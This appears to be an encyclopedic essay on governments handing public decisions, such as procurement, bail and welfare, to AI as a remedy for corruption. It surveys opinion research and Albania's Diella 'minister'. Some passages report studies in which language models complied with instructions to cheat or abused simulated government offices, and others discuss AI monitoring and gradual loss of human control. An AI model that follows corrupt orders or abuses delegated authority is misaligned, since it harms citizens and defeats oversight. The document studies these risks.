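# Handing public authority to AI because it seems less corrupt than officials

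## Why an AI official looks harder to corrupt

Governments in several countries now use artificial intelligence to help make public decisions, such as which company wins a contract, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, which benefit claims look fraudulent, and which officials to investigate. Often the aim is to save money or time, but sometimes it is to make decisions more honest. People who expect a judge or a purchasing officer to favour friends or take a bribe may prefer a machine, which has no friends and no use for money, and politicians have begun to appeal to that preference. In 2025 the Albanian government presented an AI system, Diella, as its minister for public procurement (the state's buying of goods, works and services) and described the move as part of its fight against corruption.

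These handovers give AI institutional authority, the recognised power of a court, agency or office to make decisions that bind people. For example, only a court can order a defendant held, though anyone may advise the judge. That power normally comes with limits, which may not carry over when software takes over. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from administrative law, points out that the law tightly limits agencies even where they know more than legislators and courts.

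### Corruption, bias and error

Corruption is the use of entrusted power for private gain. This definition, which is close to Transparency International's in *What is corruption?*, covers bribery, favouritism and bid rigging. The gain need not go to the person who makes the decision. According to the Basel Institute on Governance's *What is corruption*, the "narrower circle" that profits may be one official, a family or a much larger group. Dobson et al., in *Defining corruption*, add that the abuse harms the public interest and typically breaks laws or integrity standards.

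None of this settles what counts as abuse. *What Is Quality of Government?* (Rothstein and Teorell, 2008) defines it using impartiality. An official who applies a law impartially considers only those facts about the citizen or the case that the law or policy specified beforehand. More loosely, the official treats like cases alike, regardless of who the person is or what they can offer. Corruption is then a breach of impartiality for private gain, so a government can be free of corruption and still be unfair. A parliament can choose to support poor families with children without breaching impartiality, but an officer who withholds the money from families of one ethnic group does breach it, even if nobody bribed the officer.

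Suppose a welfare office wrongly refuses three claims. One claimant didn't offer the officer a bribe, another had a surname the officer distrusts, and the third had a payslip the officer misread. The first refusal comes from corruption, the second from bias and the third from error, so calling a machine less corrupt than an official is a claim about the first only. Software that calculates entitlement removes the officer's opportunity to take a bribe. It may well preserve the bias if it was trained on the office's past refusals, and it can multiply the error because one wrong rule now applies to every payslip in the country.

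Risk scores are a further problem for the idea. A risk score is a number, calculated from data about a person, that estimates the likelihood of an event such as rearrest or fraud. If the score uses a postcode that no statute mentions, the office has considered something the law did not specify beforehand. By Rothstein and Teorell's test that is partial treatment, even though no one gains from it. The office's honest intentions also do not help a person whom the score wrongly flags, known as a false positive.

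### Klitgaard's formula and what a central AI does to it

Klitgaard (1998), in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, calls corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion". Some officials resist every temptation, but when bribes are large, the chance of being caught is small and the penalty is light, many will give in. The economist's summary of where this happens, from the 1988 book *Controlling Corruption*, has become a standard tool of anti-corruption work:

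C = M + D – A

In Klitgaard's formula, corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Monopoly means that one person or office controls a good or service that others need. Discretion is the room a decision-maker has to choose between outcomes that the rules allow. Accountability is the duty to answer for the choice. The terms have no units and nobody can compute the result; Klitgaard uses the formula as a checklist for finding weak points in an institution. *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*, a post on an anti-corruption blog, calls it "affirmatively misleading". The formula is a poor predictor of corruption, partly because a state can control a great deal and stay clean. Rothstein and Teorell note that the four Nordic countries, with their high public spending and interventionist policies, rank among the least corrupt in most studies.

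Much of the appeal of an AI official is that software applies rules very strictly. Klitgaard observes in *Remarks By Robert Klitgaard at the Carter Center Conference* that clear rules are less open to corruption than systems in which official discretion is paramount. Suppose a country has forty regional offices scoring bids for road repairs, and the government replaces all that scoring with one national model. Forty officers lose the power to raise a friend's score, which is a real gain.

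The other terms change too. Monopoly has risen because every bid now goes through the same model, whereas a bidder who met a corrupt officer in one region could once try another. Front-line officials have less discretion, but a good deal remains with the people who choose what the model rewards, which past contracts it learns from and who may override it. A corrupt person's calculation also changes, since a bribe that once secured one road contract might now secure all of them. *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence* (Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill, 2022) names three ways powerholders can abuse such a system: designing it, manipulating it or applying it for their own ends. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system manipulated to steer public funds towards particular regions or constituencies.

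An AI official could be more or less accountable than a human one. An auditor can run the same bid through a model a thousand times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human officer, and *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people are. But this helps only if auditors get access and someone has to act on what they find. If a losing bidder who asks for an explanation reaches only a help desk, the process is less accountable than it was before.

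### How authority moves

Delegation means having another person or a system make all or part of a decision on one's behalf. Political scientists call whoever hands over the task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Voters are principals to a minister, and the minister is a principal to civil servants. Principals have persistent difficulty controlling agents, because an agent usually knows more about the work than the principal can observe.

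Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the six standard assumptions of principal-agent theory to AI. Four fit with little trouble: the agent's actions affect the principal's results; the principal sees those results but not the work behind them; a single principal sets the terms; and the agent pursues its objective within rules that both sides know. The other two fit less well. The theory assumes that the agent is self-interested and may shirk. An AI system has no interests of that sort, but its outputs can still depart from what the government wanted because of skewed training data, a misspecified model or a badly defined goal. The theory also assumes that the principal is strong enough to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Governments often buy AI from outside vendors under constraints they did not choose, and they are in a weak position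 to cancel once their own experts have gone. Delegating to AI therefore removes the old worry about the agent's motives but may make it harder for the principal to keep control. Wuttke and colleagues sort the control problems into assessability (whether anyone can understand the decisions), dependency (whether anyone can undo the delegation) and contestability (whether anyone can challenge the outcome).

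Authority can pass to a system in steps. In a bail hearing, the system might at first only show the judge the defendant's record and a risk score. In the second step, it recommends release or detention. In the third, its decision takes effect unless someone intervenes, and in the fourth, it decides alone. Human review, in which a person checks an automated output and has the power to change it, comes before the decision in the first two steps. In the third, it happens only if someone chooses to intervene, and in the fourth, it is at best a remedy after the fact.

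*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) adds that a person can delegate the thinking, the execution or both. A system that recommends a decision takes over some of the thinking but leaves the judge to sign the order, so governments can accurately say that a human still makes the decision. That description can mislead because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. A judge who follows every recommendation has handed over the decision, regardless of the statute. In a large organisation, it may even be hard to reconstruct who delegated what to whom.

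### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a preference for honest machines could gradually shift public authority from people to machines rests on five empirical claims. Each could turn out to be true in one country and false in another.

| Premise | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|
| People see officials as corrupt and would sooner trust an AI | Whether people prefer AI to officials they distrust |
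| An AI has no family, debts or career, so private gain cannot sway it | Albania's AI minister for public procurement; Software that searches for corrupt officials and contracts |
| Each handover that seems to work makes the next one easier | Risk scores in bail and sentencing; Language models that draft or decide judgments |
| Human capacity and human review shrink as the system takes over | What human review of automated decisions achieves |
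| The transfer becomes hard to undo | Automated welfare enforcement in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan; Why delegated authority is hard to take back |

The case for a handover rests only on the claims that people distrust officials and that machines can't be bribed, but the warning against one depends on every step of the argument. The warning fails if governments can stop halfway or easily take authority back. Whether a handover would be wrong even if it worked is a moral question, discussed in "Whether an incorruptible AI should hold public authority".

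The claim about motives is the most important, and the easiest to accept too quickly. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) interpret the Albanian appointment as a sign that the public sees powerful humans as carrying "baggage" of relationships and interests, and AIs as free of it. They add that algorithmic bias makes the contrast weaker than many people expect. A model cannot have relatives who profit from its decisions, but that does not mean it will resist an official whose relatives would.

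In an experiment from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants watched die rolls in private and earned a cent for each pip they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported for themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they delegated the reports to a machine using a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent asked for full accuracy. The dial let them obtain a lie without explicitly asking for one. In a later study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, although the experimenters paid them to comply. The models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

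The study's stakes were cents, its participants were not officials, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Current systems may refuse more often, but the structural point does not depend on the refusal rate. A corrupt minister has always needed subordinates to cooperate, and some refuse. An AI agent with nothing to gain from a bribe may also have no reason of its own to refuse a corrupt order.

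Having no private life also does not guarantee that AI agents will keep to the rules when left to themselves. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) put language models into simulated government posts, such as the treasury or the parliament, under three invented constitutions that spread power differently. Another model then searched the transcripts for abuses of authority and corrupt exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such conduct in none of its runs under the constitution with the most distributed authority and collective oversight, but in 60 per cent under a stylised federal one. GPT-5 mini did so in 30 per cent and about 42 per cent of its runs under the same two constitutions, and in 75 per cent under the third, more centralised one.

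Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that, except where a model fails almost everywhere, the structure of the institution matters more than the choice of model. Their figures support a weaker claim. Even without the one model that failed in every run under all three constitutions, the failure rate under the best constitution ranged from zero for Claude to 80 per cent for two small open models, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal. The results also come from simulations in a single software framework, and the researchers do not treat them as measurements of real states. The simulations do show that a model can abuse an office without having anyone to enrich.

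The claim that one handover eases the next so far rests more on theory than on observation. Wuttke and colleagues describe a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early gains in speed and cost win support, the support leads to wider use, and the loss of control becomes apparent only later. Leibo and colleagues describe a private version, where an assistant first keeps a person's diary, then drafts the emails, and eventually proposes goals that the person merely approves. Both accounts are plausible, but in its early stages either process would look the same as a sensible reform that stops where it should.

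### An advocate's case and the reply

In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay for the effective altruism community, Ozzie Gooen argues that AI could hold organisations to standards that people cannot reach. The essay's figures are "99.99%" integrity for a team, or "99.999% resistance to bribes or manipulation". Gooen thinks human oversight alone could never hold twenty people to that level, partly because few leaders would accept constant surveillance, whereas engineers can design an AI system from the start to be monitored constantly. Limited "AI watchers" would flag misconduct without holding executive power, and sensitive actions would need approval from both a human and an AI. This would also ease the problem of who oversees the overseers.

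Gooen does not specify whether the percentages refer to bribes offered, decisions made or years served. Still, the idea has some merit. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in ten thousand attempts, a tester needs about thirty thousand attempts without a failure. A tester can offer a model that many fake bribes in an afternoon, which would be impossible with a human official. The test is only informative if the fake bribes resemble real ones.

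Gooen answers three objections to AI in government: it raises the risk of AI seizing control, makes institutions too complex to follow, and breeds overconfidence. Gooen's answer to the first is to begin with very limited, transparent systems and widen their role as confidence grows. This is prudent engineering, but it is also almost exactly the process that worries critics, who see growing confidence as the reason people hand over more authority at each step. The safety of this approach depends on whether that confidence comes from hard tests or only from an absence of scandal.

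One reader replied that the plan "just concentrates power in whoever is building the AI" and would let corrupt people hide behind "the veneer of a 'fair algorithm'" rather than prevent corruption. The reader argued that someone could bias the training data or the reward so that a network looked neutral but favoured one side, and an inspector would find only enormous tables of numbers. Human decisions, the reader added, involve many people, which limits the damage one bad person can do. Gooen responded that humans are black boxes too, that the proposal was to augment officials, not replace them, and that AI could write conventional, checkable code for the most important tasks instead of making the decisions itself.

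The reader overstates the difficulty of detection, since testers can compare a model's outputs on matched cases without understanding how it works internally. But they would probably miss a bias that appears only when a bid contains some rare feature, and someone deliberately rigging the model would choose that kind of bias. Gooen's distinction between augmenting and replacing officials is sound, but it only describes how a system starts out, and the dispute is over whether it stays that way.

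### Four questions for every case

Real systems differ so much in purpose and design that comparison needs a fixed set of questions.

1. What was promised? A government that bought software to cut costs has not tested whether machines are more honest, and its failure does not refute the idea either.
2. What authority moved? The answer is one of the four steps, from informing to deciding alone, judged by what happened in practice as well as by what the rules laid down.
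3. What review remained? This covers who checked the output, with how much time and information, with what power to change it, and whether the affected person could force a second look.
4. What did reversal take? A minister may be able to switch a system off in a day. Elsewhere it has taken years of litigation, and the people it wronged needed repayment long after the software had stopped.

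## Whether people prefer AI to officials they distrust

The argument for handing authority to AI starts from the claim that people who see officials as corrupt would rather trust a machine. Early research on how people judge algorithms found something close to the opposite. Sunstein and Gaffe describe "algorithm aversion", a preference for human deciders even though algorithms generally perform better. They also include a weaker form, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. Causes of algorithm aversion include a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgment by algorithms, and a belief that certain human experts know things an algorithm would not use.

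Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a person or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. In every country a strong majority chose the person. That majority shrank by 11 percentage points when respondents read a short account of the data behind the algorithm, grew by only 3 points when they read a short account of the human's expertise, and shrank by 8 points when they read both. Neither account gave respondents a reason to think the human was dishonest, so these figures describe the default preference when corruption has not been mentioned.

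Opinion is more divided when people are asked about government in general. Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues asked 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries, most of them wealthy democracies, which reasons for governments using algorithms and AI they supported. About 56 per cent supported a majority of the reasons. This is compatible with the six-country result because a person can accept the reasons for using software in a tax office and still want an official to make the final decision.

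### Who wants an impartial decider

*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports three online experiments on whether suspicion of a human decision-maker changes people's choice between the human and an AI. In the first, 118 participants imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced human resources manager would decide using personal judgment and one where an AI program would decide using large amounts of data. They rated which procedure was more impartial, from −10 (the human's) to +10 (the AI's). The average rating was 4.18, but 76.7 per cent of participants chose the manager.

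The participants' other answers help to explain this. On average, they thought the manager was more likely to give them the job, and one complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Of the minority who chose the AI, 93 per cent gave its lack of bias as a reason. So people can recognise and even value impartiality without wanting to be judged impartially themselves.

In the second experiment, 369 participants were told outright that the human decider was biased. They considered four decisions: a job application, a lay-off, a university place and a loan. One group was told that the human preferred people with characteristics they had, another that the human preferred characteristics they lacked, and a third was not told the direction of the bias. The alternative was always an AI that ignored demographic facts such as gender, age and social class. The human was chosen by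 63 per cent of participants when the bias favoured them, but by only 19 per cent when it worked against them. Among those who did not know the direction, 63 per cent chose the AI.

In the third experiment, 318 participants imagined being a retail manager applying for a new post. Half imagined that people in their industry respected them, and half that people looked down on them. They then chose whether the store's current manager or an AI would interview them and make the hiring decision. In the respected group, 19.3 per cent chose the AI. In the group that imagined being looked down on, 41.4 per cent did, though most still chose the human manager.

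| What participants knew about the human | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing about bias (job application) | 23.3% |
| Biased in the participant's favour | 37% |
| Biased, direction unknown | 63% |
| Biased against the participant | 81% |
| Probably respects the participant's background | 19.3% |
| Probably looks down on the participant's background | 41.4% |

Across the three experiments, people wanted impartiality most when they expected to lose from favouritism. A builder who has lost three road contracts to the minister's cousin has good reason to want a machine to score the bids, which the cousin has good reason to oppose. But self-interest does not explain everything. In the second experiment, 37 per cent turned down a human who was biased in their favour, which suggests that some people either value fair treatment for its own sake or do not trust a biased person to stay on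 their side.

The group that did not know the direction of the bias matters most for public policy, because few citizens can tell in advance whether an official will favour them. Most of this group preferred the AI, which is the best support in these experiments for the claim that distrust leads people to machines. But Claudy and colleagues told participants that the human was definitely biased and the program definitely was not, and no real agency can guarantee that its program is unbiased. In the third experiment, where participants had to infer the human's bias and nobody assured them that the AI was unbiased, both groups preferred the human on the whole.

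None of the three experiments involved bribery. The biased officials in them had fixed tastes that an applicant could not change, whereas a corrupt official sells favours to whoever can pay. Someone who can afford a bribe and knows whom to approach may do better with a corrupt clerk than with a strict program. If the pattern holds for bribery too, demand for a machine should be strongest among people who are too poor or too poorly connected to bribe an official, and no participant in these experiments was in that position.

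### A machine without motives

Corruption requires a motive, which people seem to think AI lacks. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested this in company settings. Participants read about a firm that had appointed either an AI or a human to keep it to ethical standards when cheating would be profitable. In an experiment about a bank, 299 participants rated the human's ulterior motives at 4.36 on a seven-point scale and the AI's at 3.02. They also rated the bank with the AI higher overall, at 5.24 against 4.21.

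The next experiment, with 601 participants, aimed to confirm that the motives explained the evaluations. Nyilasy and colleagues told half the participants that the AI or the human had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear when both candidates had a bad record, but it hardly changed. Intentions to buy from the firm were 0.30 points higher with the AI when the record was bad and 0.32 points higher when participants were told nothing about the record.

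This result does not refute the explanation, because even with the bad record, participants suspected the human candidate of self-interest more than the AI (5.34 versus 4.84). But the evidence for the explanation remains mainly correlational. The result also suggests that people may keep believing a machine is honest despite evidence against it, which would benefit a government whose system someone had already rigged.

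The last experiment compared two jobs that an AI might do. In the version given to 153 participants, the company had already adopted outside rules on the treatment of workers, and the task was to apply them. In the version given to the other 149, the company had no such rules, and the task was to work out what they should be. Everyone placed a slider between 0 (a human would produce more ethical outcomes) and 100 (an AI would). The average was 46.9 for applying rules, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and 34.5 for making them, which clearly favours the human. When participants explained their answers, 35 per cent of the rule-applying group mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of the other group.

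In the earlier experiments, each participant saw only one candidate, and the AI did better than the human. When participants compared an AI directly with a human, the AI no longer had an advantage, even in the task that suited it best. The wording and the outcome measure also changed, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

Research on disputes suggests a similar division of labour. According to *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, Sela's work on online dispute software found that people thought the procedure fair when the software acted as a mediator, which helps the parties reach their own agreement, and unfair when it acted as an arbitrator, which imposes a result. The work of public offices is often harder to divide this way. A model that scores tenders appears only to apply rules, but someone still has to choose what it rewards.

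A majority preference for AI also does not always reflect distrust of people. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) asked participants whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute money among them. Over 60 per cent preferred the algorithm, but concern about human bias did not explain the preference. If a survey had found the same majority without measuring the reasons for it, readers could easily have taken the result as evidence that people wanted protection from dishonest officials.

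### Distrust of the people in office

The most direct evidence about corruption comes from comparing countries. Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024), in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, cite a finding that people from highly corrupt countries tend to support AI decision-making more than people from less corrupt ones. This is what we would expect if people favoured AI because it seems less corrupt than officials. But the comparison cannot easily isolate corruption, because highly corrupt countries also tend to differ from others in income, age and the quality of public services. People who wait months for a permit, for example, may want AI because it is faster.

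Gur and colleagues also describe a result from medicine, where people who trust the medical system trust a human doctor more than an AI. People who distrust the system show no preference for either.

In an experiment in the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025, *Ad Machina*) asked roughly 2,500 people in the United States whether they would support AI setting the base interest rate at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell respondents that either president had chosen him. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher when respondents learned that the other party's president had appointed Powell.

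DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see the chair as a member of the other side raised support by over 45 per cent. The estimate applies only to people whose view of the chair changed because of the information. DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern, presenting the same survey at a conference, gave the increase as 35 per cent of a standard deviation, a modest shift. Neither figure measures how many people wanted AI to set the rate, and a 45 per cent rise from a low starting point can leave most people opposed.

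The experiment changed only Powell's apparent loyalty, keeping the candidate, office and policy the same, and nobody in it accused him of taking money. The result resembles that of Claudy and colleagues because people became more willing to accept a machine when they thought the human belonged to someone else's camp. Many citizens may see little difference between an official who serves a party and one who takes bribes, but a remedy for partisanship may not work on bribery.

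If support for AI follows partisan distrust, it should shift between the parties' supporters when the presidency changes party. *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025) found that in every year from 2001 to 2023, trust in the Fed was highest among members of the president's party. The Americans most open to an AI central banker under one president might therefore be the least open under a president of the other party. Such shifting support would not create steady pressure to delegate, but a temporary rise could still help a government introduce an AI system at a convenient moment, and the system might remain after that support faded.

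Gur and colleagues surveyed Israelis during another period of intense political distrust, the April 2023 protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the judiciary. Their sample of 703 Jewish Israelis was representative by gender, age and place of residence. People on the left and in the centre supported AI in government decisions more than people on the right did. Gur and colleagues had expected this, partly because the left tends to be more open to innovation and partly because it had more reason to want limits on that government. A single survey cannot separate the two reasons. In one earlier study they cite, conservatives were keener on automated decision systems, while in another, liberals were keener on AI in policing. This difference is easier to explain if support depends on who holds power rather than on fixed ideology, but only repeating the Israeli survey under a different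 government would test this directly.

### Trusting a chatbot and being governed by one

Supporters of AI in government can cite the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The index draws on seven rounds of questions put to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants in trust, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

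The wording of the questions limits what this number can mean. In the surveys described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants said how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. They separately said whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Agreement with this second idea rose slightly over three rounds between March and August 2025, each with about a thousand participants.

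In a later round, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project again asked whether AI could make better decisions, and 36.6 per cent agreed that it could. But when asked how they would most like their community to handle decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding for them. Only 8.4 per cent chose a human deciding for them, so most of the resistance was to anyone taking over the decision. The most popular answer, at 49.7 per cent, was an AI that helped people understand the issues while they decided for themselves.

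A person can give all of these answers without contradiction. They can trust a chatbot more than a politician simply because they trust the politician very little. They can also believe that a machine would make better decisions and still object to giving it the power to make them.

People also come to trust chatbots in circumstances unlike those of government. A user can ignore a chatbot's advice or ask a different chatbot, but a claimant cannot ignore a decision to stop a benefit or choose who makes it. Users want a chatbot to act in their interests, which is partly the wrong quality in an official, because a procurement officer who took one bidder's side would no longer be impartial.

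The 2025 index found that 55 per cent trusted chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that build them. Chatbot users may rarely think about those companies, but a bidder who loses a tender decided by a privately supplied AI has good reason to ask who made it, who set it up and who can change it. Distrust of the supplier, and of the government that bought the system, could then weaken the bidder's trust in the AI.

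Answers became firmer as the stakes rose. In the later round, the Collective Intelligence Project told participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6 per cent said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One of the most widely shared explanations was that humans should decide because they live with the effects.

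Support for assistance was much wider. For everyday administrative decisions, 45.4 per cent wanted help from an AI and 27.2 per cent wanted help from a human. For spending local money, the figures were 47.8 and 28.0 per cent. A third of participants would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting in person. Many people would therefore welcome a system that only informs, the first of the four steps by which authority can move, but reject one that decides alone. The published answers provide much less evidence about the two steps in between.

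The sample leaves out many of the people most exposed to corrupt officials. The Collective Intelligence Project recruits participants online, and they tend to be city dwellers and heavy users of digital tools. In the later round, 67 per cent were under 35. The project warns that its survey is not nationally representative. Older people in rural areas, who may depend on a single local office for land papers or a pension, could answer quite differently.

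### How the comparison changes the answer

People usually judge an AI official by comparing it with a human, and merely bringing that human to mind can change their opinion. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues showed this in an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, including Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland. They asked participants how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the selection and if human recruiters did, varying only the order of the two questions.

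The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who considered AI first became more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who considered human recruiters first became less worried about discrimination by AI. The comparison favoured AI in either order.

The university's summaries give no effect sizes, so the shift may be small even though the sample was large. The experiment measured worry about discrimination, which is only one factor in choosing between an AI and a human. The first experiment by Claudy and colleagues showed that people can rate a machine as fairer and still choose the human.

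In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may dwell on the failings of human officials instead of showing that a particular system is fair. This could work even if the system is biased, because the comparison can change people's opinions without telling them anything about the system. Anti-corruption campaigns inherently make this comparison. A minister who introduces an AI system by describing years of bribery gets the audience thinking about the worst officials before anyone has examined the software.

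How an office delivers its decisions also affects how fair they seem. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, note that people often see automated decisions in legal settings as less fair than human ones. In their experiments, with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision, giving reasons made decisions seem fairer. Giving reasons is therefore a better way for governments to win acceptance than attacking their own staff, provided the reasons describe how the system actually reached its result. A fluent explanation written afterwards might make a decision seem just as fair without showing the claimant the actual reasoning, which they would need to challenge it.

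### Conditional preference or pressure to delegate

These studies support a narrower claim than the one the argument depends on. Many people believe that AI is more impartial than humans, and some of them will choose it when they have a specific reason to expect unfair treatment from a person. Without such a reason, most still want a human. In the experiments by Claudy and colleagues, the share choosing AI ranged from 19 to 81 per cent depending on what participants knew about the human, so it is hard to say that the public generally prefers either one.

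A preference for AI officials would put pressure on governments to delegate only if citizens demanded such officials, voted for parties that promised them, or punished governments that refused. None of these researchers measured any of those things, or traced a government's decision to adopt a system to see whether public opinion had influenced it. It is at least as plausible that governments choose a system for their own reasons and then use public distrust to defend it. The European experiment suggests that this defence could work, which would make the preference politically useful even if citizens never demand AI officials.

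The biggest gap is that little of the evidence comes from highly corrupt countries. The experiments that offered a choice between a fair machine and a human known to be biased used small groups of paid online participants, who imagined decisions about jobs, loans and university places. The larger surveys cover mostly rich countries or young internet users, and the only evidence here from highly corrupt countries is one cross-national pattern. The experiments also did not say who owned the machine, so they give little indication of what people would choose if they knew. A more useful experiment would ask people who regularly pay bribes for permits or hospital care to choose between their usual office and an AI, and would tell them who runs the AI. In a highly corrupt country, that would normally be the same government whose officials they distrust.

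## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

When the Albanian government promised an honest AI minister for public procurement in September 2025, the country ranked 80th of 180 in Transparency International's corruption index. The mayor of the capital, Tirana, had spent months in pre-trial detention on suspicion of corruption in awarding public contracts, according to Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper. The Tirana Times reports that the European Commission has repeatedly named corruption in procurement as a major obstacle to Albania joining the European Union.

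### From chatbot to cabinet

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) runs e-Albania, the portal through which people obtain official documents and use hundreds of public services. In January 2025 it added a virtual assistant called Diella, which appears as a woman in traditional dress. AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. By September 2025, according to official figures, the assistant had helped to issue 36,600 documents and provided nearly 1,000 services, work that did not involve choosing between competing companies.

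That month the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join the cabinet as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Manila Bulletin (2025) quotes his promise that "public tenders will be 100% free of corruption". Dawn (2025) reported that Diella would be "entrusted with all decisions on public tenders". This is the last of the four steps by which authority can move, in which a system decides alone.

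Opposition MPs banged their desks and shouted over Rama's presentation of the new minister until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. They called the appointment unconstitutional. The avatar replied in a speech to parliament that the real danger to constitutions had always been "the inhumane decisions of those in power".

### Who is responsible in law

The president's decrees gave Diella much less than the announcement had. Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed the prime minister, and decree 333 of 15 September appointed the rest of the cabinet. Rama told parliament that Diella came under the decree as part of the prime minister's responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

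Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected the request by a majority. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the statement in which the Court held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers.

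The Court decided the case on its own jurisdiction and did not rule on whether a country may have an AI minister. It may review general rules, but it found that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and set no general rule. It may settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the members of parliament were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one. It may also examine whether an office-holder is eligible, but it found that there was no office-holder in this case. The decrees therefore remain in force without a ruling that they are constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

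The Court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the Court described Diella as a computer program without legal capacity, used to process data in procurement. According to the Court, Diella is not legally a minister, and it is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, assets or legal liability of its own.

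This prevents Rama from blaming a bad award on an independent minister, which is a clear benefit. But it also means that the constitutional checks on ministers, such as the rules on eligibility and incompatible positions, do not apply to Diella. Those checks exist partly to expose a minister's outside interests. A program has no such interests, but the people who build and instruct it may have many, and the Court's reasoning does not extend the checks to them.

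### Announced and exercised powers

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing. A specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, will plan and run tenders for the central ministries, with advice from the United Nations' procurement office, UNOPS. Diella's part in the event was a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

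In his speech, published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama described nearly all of Diella's procurement work in the future tense. He said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Companies would no longer have to collect certificates for each bid, because Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, drawn from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also supervise technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. It was "being prepared" to offer algorithms for every stage, though people would still make the decisions.

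| Task | What the government announced | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people use e-Albania | A virtual assistant (January 2025) | In use |
| Deciding who wins tenders | "All decisions" (September 2025) | Officials decide, and Rama says they will go on doing so |
| Gathering companies' documents | One virtual file per company (November 2026) | Part of a system still to be built |
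| Writing specifications and setting price ceilings | Diella's supervision (November 2026) | In preparation |
| Examining and scoring bids | Diella's supervision (November 2026) | In preparation |

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. The Constitutional Court wrote as if Diella already processed procurement data, but Zëri's account of the ruling gives no example of a tender in which it did. So the promise of corruption-free tenders remains untested more than a year after Diella's appointment.

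The plan announced in September 2025 was for Diella to decide every tender alone. By November 2026, the plan was for it to inform and recommend, the first two of the four steps, while officials decided. So far, this is evidence against critics' fear that each handover leads to a bigger one. But Diella's planned role now covers more of the process, including the specification and the price ceiling, which can matter more than the final signature.

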